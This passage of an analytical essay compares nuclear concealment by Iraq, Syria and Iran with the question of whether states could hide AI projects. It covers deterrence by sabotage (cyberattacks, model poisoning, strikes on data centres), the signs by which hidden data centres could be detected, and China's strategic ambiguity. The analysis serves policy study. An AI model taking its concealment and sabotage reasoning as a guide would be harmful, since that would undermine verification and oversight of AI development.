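When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. Allison and Herzog say Iraq had exploited gaps in the inspection system around undeclared sites and foreign procurement. A defector helped reveal Iraq's calutrons, machines for enriching uranium, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

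The raid on Osirak may well have delayed Iraq's route to a plutonium bomb, but it left Israel and the United States knowing far less about what Iraq was doing. Secrecy then protected the programme for almost ten years, though Iraq did not produce a bomb in that time. Iraq lost the programme after invading Kuwait, and detection had little to do with the loss.

### Syria and Iran

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. It resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon and would have produced about 25 MW of heat. To hide it, Syria put false walls and a roof around it, ran cooling water through buried pipes so that it needed no cooling tower, and installed no air defences, since these would have suggested the site was worth defending. The finished building was about 50 metres across and looked like an ordinary industrial block.

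In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside the reactor building, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed the site on 6 September, when American officials thought the reactor was close to operating. The disguise had worked against satellites for years, but it also meant leaving the reactor undefended.

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran had planned underground halls there for about 50,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It later built a smaller plant for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, apparently because it knew that American, British and French leaders had found out. Those leaders announced the plant's existence a few days later.

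After 2002 Iran behaved more like a hedger. It kept much of the work under inspection and stopped short of a weapon, which left it in the danger period for more than twenty years. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could have a weapon within a year or even a few months, although American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow and Natanz and fired missiles at a third site, Isfahan.

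The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then restricted inspections. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, and the agency said it could no longer account for the uranium. As in Iraq, attacking facilities that inspectors could visit reduced what they could see.

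People gave away much of what these states had hidden. An Iraqi defector, a careless Syrian official and an Iranian exile group each revealed something that outsiders had missed or could not prove publicly.

### How close is too close?

A rival that discovers a nuclear programme often does nothing for years. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe explained why in a 2016 article, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. In their model, one state invests in a bomb while another gets imperfect information about its progress. Attacking is expensive and the programme may fail on its own, so the second state prefers to wait until it thinks the first is close to success. This fits the historical record, in which a programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive attack better than its mere existence does.

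Suppose that an attack would cost the rival $20, the other state getting a bomb would cost it $100, and the programme has a 20% chance of collapsing in any year. The rival does better to wait if it thinks the chance of the programme producing a bomb that year is below 5%. At exactly 5%, waiting costs $20 on average, the same as attacking now, because the 5% chance of a bomb adds $5 and the 75% chance of still having to attack adds $15.

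A state that can't hide a programme can still protect it by hiding how far along it is. Rivals knew about Natanz for more than two decades before they bombed it. Boasting of being close to success is dangerous for the same reason.

### The threat to sabotage AI

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid. The three think the great powers already deter each other in this way, because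 AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) presents the same idea as a ladder of escalation, from cyberattacks and the "poisoning" of models (corrupting them so that they malfunction) up to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. Some of the lower rungs may be cheap. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (April 2025) covered a warning that inexpensive sabotage could disable leading data centres for months.

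A threat like this gives a state a reason to restrain itself, but also a reason to hide. Suppose an open bid for dominance would be worth $40 and a secret one, which has to be smaller and slower, would be worth $25. With no threat, the state builds openly. Now suppose a rival will wreck any bid it detects, and would detect an open bid 90% of the time and a secret one 30% of the time. The open bid is now worth $4 on average and the secret one $17.50. If the programme costs $10, the state goes ahead in secret. If it costs $20, the state gives up.

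So the threat works best where secrecy is expensive and unreliable. Elsewhere, it may lead states to replace visible projects with secret ones, much as the raid on Osirak did. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on espionage to find such projects, and they favour greater transparency so that states don't attack by mistake.

The threatening state also has reason to hide its capabilities. If it reveals a secret way into a rival's data centre, the rival will close it, but if it keeps quiet, the rival may doubt the threat. The state could demonstrate its access by causing a small malfunction, but the rival might mistake that for a routine fault or the start of a larger attack.

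The threat of a preventive attack also needs a line that both sides can recognise. The start-up date of Iraq's Osirak reactor could serve as one, but an AI project can move from serving customers to seeking dominance without any change to the building. A state that knows roughly where its rival draws the line will try to appear just below it.

### A data centre and an enrichment hall

A frontier data centre is much harder to hide than a small enrichment plant. A modern centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can fit in about 600 square metres and run on about 0.1 MW, roughly what a large shop uses. The largest AI data centre by computing power supply, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 MW according to Epoch AI, about ten thousand times as much.

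| | Small centrifuge plant | Frontier AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 600 square metres | A campus of very large buildings |
| Power | About 0.1 MW | Up to about 1,000 MW for the computers alone |
| Dispersal | Several small plants can share the work | Several sites can share a training run, with difficulty |
| Copying the result | Each bomb needs more uranium | A finished model is a file that can be copied |

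Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power, and found that the largest sites take between one and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of total power. This gives a rival a long time to notice such a site. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, so a state that wants to match the leaders in secret has to hide more each year.

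A trained AI model is easier to protect from attack than enriched uranium because it can be copied. Iran could move its uranium but couldn't duplicate it, whereas a state that has trained a model can store copies in many places. Bombing the original data centre would then destroy the hardware but leave the copies intact, so an attacker has to strike before training ends, or at least before the copies spread.

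Destroying data centres would still limit how much work a copied model could do, because the model needs chips to run on. A state developing AI may also be vulnerable to attack for longer than one building a bomb. A few working nuclear weapons can deter an attack at once, whereas a state with a powerful new model must first turn it into weapons or defences.

Rivals may also decide to steal a state's AI model. According to the report that TIME described, neither AI laboratories nor existing data centres could keep a determined state from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival that expects to get a copy has less reason to bomb the programme.

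### Could a large project stay secret?

Whether a project can be hidden depends on how large it is and how hard its owner tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how much less visible data centres are at smaller sizes. The sizes below are in H100-equivalents.

| Chips | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
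| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers that look out of place on a small building |
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply |

A cooling tower would stand out on a 10,000-chip site, which needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings. In one test, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. The 10 MW limit rests on this single study and its tiny sample of smaller sites, so intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

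Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state works at concealment, outsiders can't fully rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to achieve. About a million chips have no known owner, which roughly limits the size of the largest hidden cluster. Some of the chips in such a cluster could be smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

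Electricity use may also reveal a hidden data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests monitoring power grids, but notes that a state might covertly generate its own supply, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. A data centre could also be mistaken for another heavy user of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw as much as 500 MW and, like data centres, run around the clock.

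A state could also split training among several sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that developers are getting better at training a model across many smaller clusters, which weakens inspections aimed at single large sites. But a state that split 100,000 chips among ten sites would need ten staffs, ten power supplies and fast connections between the sites, and anyone involved could talk, as people did in Iraq.

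The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made one of the few estimates of how much AI compute a whole country could hide. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the group's estimate that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, in a future with at least 100 million in total. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before an international agreement and that the United States enforces the agreement competently. The group adds that the figure doesn't allow for the chance of later detection, that its own team disagreed about covert projects, and that a project of that size would very probably be discovered.

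A state that hid 100,000 chips would have about as many as the world's leading data centre had in mid-2024. By 2026 the largest data centre had more than a million, and Epoch AI expected the biggest training run of late 2027 to need around 2.5 million if trends held. The hidden site would have 4% of that number. Better algorithms would let the state train a much stronger model than anyone could have trained on the same chips in 2024, but they would also help developers with far more chips, unless the hidden project kept its methods to itself.

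A state is therefore unlikely to match the leaders from a secret site. It has a much better chance of hiding a project inside a publicly known one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. AI companies rent capacity from other firms, sometimes under secret terms. A government could do the same, and a rival would then have to find out which machines to sabotage.

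The balance between hiding and detection may change. In the nuclear case, Allison and Herzog expect the technology that helps hiders to improve steadily because commercial demand drives it, while detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis. Nuclear inspectors, for example, got broader powers only after the discoveries in Iraq. Efforts to detect secret AI projects have started before any comparable crisis, although the easiest data centres to find are those whose owners aren't hiding them.

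### Would anyone attack?

The case for hiding a programme assumes that a rival would otherwise attack it, which several scholars doubt. Governments may not consider AI threatening enough to justify an attack. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers, but they warn that believing it could would give states a motive for preventive war. Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If it isn't, rivals would have less reason to attack it to stop it from winning.

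*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists what a rival of the United States would have to believe before it felt that its survival was at stake: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would want to use it to destroy or subjugate other countries. If a rival gave each of these a 30% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, it would put the chance of all three at less than 3%. The rival might also expect to catch up later.

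Even a low chance of completion can justify an attack. In the example based on Bas and Coe's model, a 5% chance within the year was enough, because the attacker stood to lose fairly little by attacking and a great deal if the bomb was built. A leader who thinks defeat would mean the end of the country might attack even if the chance were lower.

Nuclear weapons should make that leader more cautious. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when Israel struck them, but the United States, China and Russia each enter the AI danger period with the kind of deterrent that Iraq was trying to build. Patell and Guest caution, though, that a state that fears for its existence might still risk nuclear war.

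Threats of retaliation are weaker against covert saboteurs, who may expect to stay anonymous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that everyone would know about a large bombing raid, whereas the victim of a cyberattack, an assassination or a sabotaged component might never be sure who was responsible. A nuclear-armed state thus has little need to hide its data centres from bombers, but it may have good reason to hide the layout of its networks and the names of its key researchers.

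Mueller lists concealment among the ways to avert an attack, along with stronger defences, threats of retaliation and reassurance. Patell and Guest develop the idea of reassurance. They suggest that the United States show openly that it would not threaten its rivals' survival even if AI gave it the means. It could promise this in public, train its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, or use hardware limits to avoid building systems with certain abilities. More speculatively, it could help rivals acquire defences, or take steps that would make an attack on them impossible.

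Patell and Guest acknowledge that an aggressive government could make the same promises as a sincere one and break them once it had its advantage. The gains might be so large that no ordinary penalty would deter it. Even a sincere government can be replaced, or can change its mind once it has so much power. They think reassurance would probably fail with a rival that was certain the United States would succeed and be hostile. It has a better chance with a rival that is unsure, because that rival only has to become somewhat less afraid.

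A government that hides a programme will also find it hard to reassure its rivals. It can't demonstrate limits on a programme it denies having, and if the programme comes to light, its rivals will wonder what else it has concealed. Washington also can't easily avoid suspicion by leaving the work to private companies. According to research that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after the company's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go.

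## Staying vague before several audiences: Iraq

A state that wants its neighbour to fear it may also need a great power to think it harmless. Even if it tells them different stories in private, both usually end up judging the same evidence, because governments share intelligence and read each other's newspapers. Staying vague can work if some level of suspicion frightens the neighbour without provoking the great power.

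Suppose the neighbour would gain $30 by attacking the state if it has no secret weapon and lose $70 if it has one. The neighbour attacks if it thinks the chance of a weapon is below 30%. Attacking to remove the weapon would cost the great power $20, and leaving it in place would cost $40, so the great power attacks if it thinks the chance is above 50%. The state is safe as long as both put the chance between 30% and 50%.

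Now suppose something frightens the great power, and it expects the weapon to cost it $200. It will attack if it thinks the chance that the state has the weapon is above 10%. No single belief about the weapon deters both adversaries any longer, so the state has to choose which attack to risk.

### Why ambiguity can replace weapons

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) studies a simpler case with one audience. A small power decides in secret whether to invest in advanced weapons, and the investment may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack.

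The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power is unarmed. The small power doesn't know which type it faces. The big power doesn't know whether the small power's leader is reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists, and inspectors can't find that out. An armed small power may therefore refuse inspections because revealing its weapons could make its leader look reckless. An unarmed one refuses because an opportunist would attack if it knew there were no weapons.

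Suppose attacking an unarmed state is worth anything from −$30 to $30 to the big power, with every value equally likely. Attacking an armed state costs the big power $40 more. The leader has a 10% chance of being reckless. Leaving the weapons alone costs the big power $100 if the leader is reckless and $10 if the leader is normal. The big power is then a dove 50% of the time, an opportunist 35% and a hawk 15%. The small power's programme costs $9 and works half the time. An attack costs the small power $50 if it is unarmed and $5 if it is armed.

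| | Inspections always reveal the truth | Nobody ever sees inside |
|---|---|---|
| Small power tries to arm | 100% | 70% |
| It ends up armed | 50% | 35% |
| Chance of attack if unarmed | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if armed | 15% | 40% |

When inspections always reveal the truth, being unarmed is so dangerous that the small power always tries to arm. Ambiguity partly substitutes for weapons by lowering the risk an unarmed state faces to 40%. At that risk, the programme saves the small power $9 on average, exactly what it costs, so a normal leader gains nothing on balance from arming and chooses not to a third of the time.

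The drawback is that opportunists now have to guess whether the small power is armed, and some attack a state whose weapons would have deterred them. In this example, ambiguity makes the small power less likely to arm but raises the overall chance of an attack from 32.5% to 40%. Baliga and Sjöström find that every kind of big power can gain from ambiguity if weapons are moderately expensive. If they are very expensive, the small power won't arm anyway, and if they are very cheap, it will probably arm whatever the big power does.

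The big power can also send a message first. Hawks and doves have already decided whether to attack, so inspections wouldn't change their decision, and they send a conciliatory message to discourage arming. Only an opportunist whose decision depends on the facts sends a tough message, which is in effect a demand for inspections. In the example, this type values an attack at between about $3 and $8. The small power then always tries to arm, because it expects to have to show what it has. It admits the inspectors if it succeeds and refuses them if it fails, in which case the big power correctly concludes that it is weak and attacks.

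Fearon found that cheap talk changes nothing when every kind of speaker wants the listener to believe the same thing. Here different kinds of big power want the listener to believe different things, so their words can be informative. But if hawks are common enough compared with doves, a conciliatory message no longer reassures anyone.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq refused inspections for years even though it had almost nothing to hide, and US officials took the refusal as a sign that it had weapons. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and had made relief from severe economic sanctions depend on compliance.

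Hussein Kamil, a son-in-law of the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein, persuaded the regime to declare only the weapons it thought outsiders already knew about. That year Iraq secretly destroyed most of the others, along with many of the records that could have proved the destruction. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based partly on recordings of Saddam's meetings, finds that Iraq admitted things mainly when inspectors already had evidence. In July 1995, for instance, Iraq acknowledged a biological weapons programme but denied having put the agents into weapons.

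Kamil defected to Jordan the next month. The regime didn't know what he would reveal, so it moved boxes of hidden documents to a chicken farm he owned and tipped off the inspectors. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time, it convinced foreign governments that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

The inspectors began investigating how Iraq concealed its programmes and asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces. Saddam feared the inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers, a former official told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion and published its findings in *Regime Strategic Intent*. Saddam also doubted that cooperation would ever end the sanctions. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations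 on weapons. In 1998 Saddam assured his advisers that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". Iraq stopped cooperating that August, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

Weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under threat of war. In December Saddam ordered full cooperation and told his generals that Iraq had no banned weapons. According to his deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, this surprised the generals, because Saddam's boasting had led many to believe in some hidden capability. By 18 March 2003 the inspectors had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. The invasion began two days later. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq still had stocks of banned weapons, though it couldn't rule out militarily insignificant remnants.

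### Why Iraq convinced nobody

The best-known explanation is that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. He believed chemical weapons had helped save his regime during the war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he felt he had to keep up the appearance of having such weapons, even though he needed to disarm to get sanctions lifted. In 2004 he told an FBI interrogator that the Iranian threat was "the major factor" in his refusal to readmit inspectors, according to notes quoted by The Spokesman-Review.

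The evidence for a bluff is weaker than this suggests. Much of it comes from prisoners, and two of Saddam's officials said he never openly discussed such a policy. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new support for it. Other parts of the FBI notes, quoted by the Mail & Guardian, show Saddam worrying that inspectors would reveal to Iran where an attack would do the most damage. He could have feared this without pretending to have any weapons. A bluff also doesn't explain why he opened the country to inspectors in the last months before the war.

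*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers a different explanation. Each new admission made sanctions less likely to end because it proved that Iraq had lied before, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq had made this problem much worse by secretly burning, blowing up and burying weapons, because nobody could ever verify how many there had been. Saddam later acknowledged that destroying them without inspectors present was a mistake (Battle, 2009, *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*).

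The regime also had trouble getting its own people to cooperate. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), in a talk called *Cheaters Dilemma*, described ministers who spent hours pleading with staff to obey orders to help the inspectors. Some people hid valuable documents in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. In 2002 Iraq told officials never to mention nerve gas. It no longer had any, but outsiders took such precautions as attempts to hide evidence.

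Early that year Iraq considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, break non-proliferation rules and reveal details of Iraq's missiles. Their objections did not focus mainly on looking weak. That is some evidence against the idea that Saddam was bluffing, although he may never have told these officials about a bluff.

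Debs and Monteiro, whose model of secret arming appears earlier, see the invasion from Washington's side as a rational preventive attack under uncertainty. They argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders less confident of detecting threats in time and more afraid of what an Iraqi bomb might do. Those leaders also expected the war to cost far less than deterring a nuclear-armed Iraq. North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, but it could have inflicted heavy damage with conventional weapons if attacked.

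The political scientist David Lake doubts that a purely rational account can explain the war. He argues that states always have secrets and can never fully commit themselves, so these problems alone can't explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not another country. He puts more weight on self-delusion. The United States ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes and gave little thought to the cost of governing the country afterwards. Saddam misjudged American resolve and sent mixed signals because he was addressing Iran, potential rebels at home and the United States at once. Lake also questions how uncertain the US administration was, since nearly everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons.

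Debs and Monteiro reply that these problems are always present but vary in severity, which is how their theory distinguishes Iraq from North Korea. They accept that Saddam may have been vague because he had several audiences. But he had addressed the same audiences for more than a decade before the invasion, so they don't think his vagueness caused the war.

Their reply explains the timing, but the audiences still matter. In the example of the neighbour and the great power, the state can safely stay vague until the great power becomes more afraid, after which staying vague brings an attack. Debs and Monteiro have more difficulty explaining why hundreds of inspections did so little to change American minds. Lake's emphasis on self-delusion fits that better.

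The cheater's dilemma seems to best explain Iraq's behaviour, though fear of Iran may also have led it to refuse inspectors between 1998 and 2002. Better proof of disarmament might still not have prevented the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into a security school, which thinks Washington mainly wanted to remove a threat, and a hegemony school, which thinks it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, disarmament alone would not have satisfied Washington. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports that in March 2003 President George W. Bush privately said American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left.

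### Claims about AI that everyone can read

A government with a large AI programme may want to look strong to investors, allies and its own public, but weak to the foreign officials who set export controls. If its leading company tells investors it is about to catch up with the best American models, officials in Washington will read that too. If the government then insists the country is years behind, investors may worry.

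A state could try to send different messages to different audiences by praising its models and complaining that it has too few chips. Both claims might be true, and each might reach its intended audience. But an official who hears both may conclude that a country that builds good models with few chips would build much better ones with more. The complaints also suggest that export controls are working.

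Vagueness avoids these contradictions, but it may suddenly stop being safe. A major cyberattack by AI agents could make a rival act on suspicions it had tolerated for years, even if the state had no part in the attack and had not changed its own programme.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, ambiguity protects an unarmed state from an opportunistic attacker. It is less useful to the United States and China, which already have nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. A smaller country without nuclear weapons might gain more by leaving others unsure whether it had powerful AI for cyberattacks, and it might then spend less on building any.

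The cheater's dilemma could be even harder with AI. Suppose a state secretly trained a dangerous model in breach of an agreement and later deleted it. Inspectors can dig up the remains of buried weapons, but a deleted file may leave very little trace, and nobody could be sure that no copy survived. The state would do better to keep the training records and let inspectors watch the deletion, but that would mean admitting the breach. It would have little reason to do that if it expected the same punishment either way, as Saddam did. A rival that wants the truth therefore has to offer credible relief from punishment in return.

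## China's "hide your strength, bide your time" and its abandonment

For much of the 1990s, China had a simpler problem than Iraq because it mainly wanted other countries to leave it alone while its economy grew. Its leaders called their strategy *taoguang yanghui*, which foreigners usually translate as "hide your strength, bide your time".

"Hide your strength, bide your time" sums up the advice that Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, gave after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Western countries had imposed sanctions, and communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe. Deng told his colleagues to observe calmly, hold their ground and respond with composure. In 1992 he said that China would gain influence if it worked for some years without drawing attention to itself. It is unclear whether he ever used the slogan in its current form, but his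 successor, Jiang Zemin, used it in the late 1990s and paired it with advice to "accomplish something". The foreign ministry seems to have promoted the phrase partly to restrain hardliners in China's army.

### A hidden sword or a low profile?

In *Diplomatic words of wisdom*, Yang (2011), a former vice foreign minister, gives the literal meaning of the phrase as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity" and insists that it means keeping a low profile. He recalls a senior American diplomat asking him when China planned to show the United States the sword it was hiding under the table.

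The Pentagon helped spread the idea that China was hiding its strength. In 2002 its first report on Chinese military power used the translation "hide our capabilities and bide our time", and six later reports repeated it. Xiong Guangkai, a retired Chinese general, objected in 2010 that this wording suggests a country concealing its abilities until it can make a comeback. Global Times' *Context, not history, matters for Deng’s famous phrase* reports a similar objection from Zhao Qizheng, a former head of China's government information office. But in the newspaper's English, even Zhao's preferred reading includes "hide our capacities and bide our time". Some scholars also point out that in classical Chinese the phrase can describe a strategic ruse.

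We can't tell what Deng's successors intended from dictionary definitions of the slogan. A country that keeps quiet because it wants peace may behave for decades like one that keeps quiet until it can win a war.

### How looking weak buys time

Deng's advice makes sense for any rising state whose rivals could unite against it. Suppose joining a coalition against such a state would cost a neighbour $10 in lost trade, while staying out would cost it $50 if the rising state became both strong and hostile. The neighbour joins once it thinks the chance of that is above 20%.

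If the neighbour thinks the state, once strong, would have a 40% chance of being hostile, it joins when it puts the chance of the state becoming strong above 50%. Suppose the neighbour's estimate of that chance starts at 20% and rises by five percentage points a year. It then joins after about six years. The state gains two more years if it hides enough of its strength to lower the estimate by ten points. If it instead behaves mildly enough that the neighbour puts the chance of hostility at 25%, it gains six years, because the neighbour now waits until the chance of strength passes 80%.

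Hiding can also backfire if a neighbour discovers the deception. The neighbour might raise its estimate of hostility to 60%, and would then join once it put the chance that the state was strong above one in three. A low profile like the one Yang describes could therefore be a better policy than hiding, even for a state with hostile plans.

### Doshi's reading and its critics

Rush Doshi, a political scientist who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the doctrine was always temporary. In *The long game*, Doshi (2021) draws on Communist Party speeches, memoirs and official records to argue that Chinese strategy depends on how powerful and threatening China's leaders think the United States is. Tiananmen, the 1991 Gulf War and the Soviet collapse persuaded them that the United States was now China's main adversary, so they tried to weaken American power in Asia without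 provoking a confrontation.

The strategy shaped what China built as well as what it said. China put off buying aircraft carriers, which were expensive, vulnerable and likely to alarm its neighbours. Instead it invested in mines, submarines and the first ballistic missile designed to hit ships. Foreigners could see many of these weapons, but a minefield near China's coast looks less like preparation for conquest than a carrier does.

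In Doshi's account, the 2008 financial crisis convinced Chinese leaders that American power was declining. President Hu Jintao told a conference of ambassadors in 2009 that there had been "a major change in the balance of international forces", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi’s “The Long Game”*. He told them to keep a low profile but "actively" accomplish something. The added adverb mattered because Party texts treated the two halves of the formula as near opposites, so stressing one meant moving away from the other, as Brookings' *Hu’s to blame for China’s foreign assertiveness?* explains. E-International Relations' *Hu Jintao’s Foreign Policy Legacy* notes, however, that Hu's leadership never openly abandoned Deng's line.

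Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, thought that commentators exaggerated how much Chinese behaviour had changed. In 2010, for example, China made a new threat to punish American companies that sold arms to Taiwan, but he found no sign that it had carried out the threat. He also found no evidence that Hu and the other top foreign policy makers believed power had shifted much. In December 2010 the leadership had authorised an essay by Dai Bingguo, a senior official, that reaffirmed Deng's approach.

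Hu's speech appeared in his selected works in 2016, three years after Johnston's article. It weakens Johnston's argument about what the leaders believed, but not his evidence about how they behaved. Hu also wanted to preserve the low profile, so his speech doesn't flatly contradict Dai's essay. But the essay, which was written for publication, was more reassuring than what Hu had told his ambassadors.

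Mastro (2022), in *China's Grand Strategy*, accepts much of Doshi's history up to 2016 but disputes that it shows a plan to displace the United States globally. Chinese leaders said their restraint depended on the balance of power, so one could expect it to end, but this doesn't mean they had already decided what would replace it. Mastro suggests that they wanted enough power to choose later, and compares this to Deng's maxim about crossing a river by feeling for the stones. If she is right, foreign spies looking for a secret plan behind China's modesty might have found nothing because its leaders had not made one.

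Scobell and He (2026) also doubt that China has a detailed scheme to bring down the United States. They describe China's leaders as inwardly focused and afraid that Washington wants to break up the country and end Party rule. But that fear could have led them to hide China's strength even if they had no ambition to dominate the world.

### Targets for everyone to read

Xi Jinping, who became Party leader in 2012, moved further from the doctrine. In October 2013 he told a conference on relations with neighbouring countries that China should be "striving for achievement". According to Brookings, he rarely mentioned Deng's phrase, and one of the few times he did, he called on China to "step out from" it.

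Industrial policy became equally open. In May 2015 the government published Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten industries, including computer chips, robotics and aircraft. The government wanted Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Foreign companies could see from these targets how much of their business Beijing hoped to replace.

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan followed in July 2017 and had three stages. China was to keep pace with the world's most advanced AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and lead the world and be its main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030.

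Beijing needed provincial officials, banks, universities and thousands of companies to act on its AI targets, and it couldn't give secret orders to so many people. Local governments soon announced AI plans of their own. But publishing the targets also let Washington read them, which seems risky for a government trying to delay a coalition against it.

### Dropping the slogans

In March 2018 the US government published an investigation of Chinese trade practices that repeatedly cited Made in China 2025, and then aimed tariffs at the industries in the plan. Beijing responded by talking about the plan less. Reuters found that Xinhua, the state news agency, had mentioned it in more than 140 Chinese-language items in the first five months of 2018 but stopped in early June. In March 2019 the premier's annual report to the legislature left the plan out for the first time since its launch.

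Xi also dropped the term "military-civil fusion" from his Party congress reports. This was Beijing's name for sharing technology and resources between civilian organisations and the armed forces, and Xi had chaired a commission on it since 2017. American officials used the term to justify tighter export controls and visa restrictions. It appeared in Xi's 2017 report, but his 2022 report used a vaguer phrase about integrating national strategies and capabilities.

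Chinese leaders often replace old slogans, so a drop in mentions of one doesn't prove concealment. But the timing of the drop for Made in China 2025 strongly suggests a response to American pressure, and the government kept supporting the same industries. In 2024 it set up its third national chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that officials were considering a successor to Made in China 2025 and might give it another name to avoid Western criticism.

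Beijing's silence about the 2015 plan after 2018 could not undo what Washington had already learned from translating it. The silence may have made trade talks a little easier, and it gave foreign politicians fewer new statements to quote, but it also gave suspicious Americans another example of China hiding its intentions. If Beijing had kept the plan quiet from the start, it might have gained a few years, though secrecy would have done the plan itself some harm.

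### What Chinese leaders say about AI

China's leaders talk about AI constantly, with a mixture of pride and complaint. In April 2025 Xi admitted that China had gaps to close. That July Premier Li Qiang told an AI conference in Shanghai that a shortage of chips was holding the technology back. In October the Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. But in his New Year address on 31 December, Xi praised the competition among Chinese AI models and said that the country had made breakthroughs in its own chips.

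Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone can test, so this isn't hiding in the sense the Pentagon had in mind. It also isn't much like Khrushchev's boasting about missiles, because officials are proudest of things outsiders can check. They admit to a chip shortage, but foreign governments already know about it because their export controls helped cause it. The admission tells those governments little, and it supports the case for spending more on domestic chips. None of these statements reveals much about military AI or unreleased models.

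China's leaders may also care less than Americans assume about having the most capable model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from March 2026, describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 fits this view. It aims to have new AI devices and software agents in use across more than 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these adoption targets with models several months behind the best.

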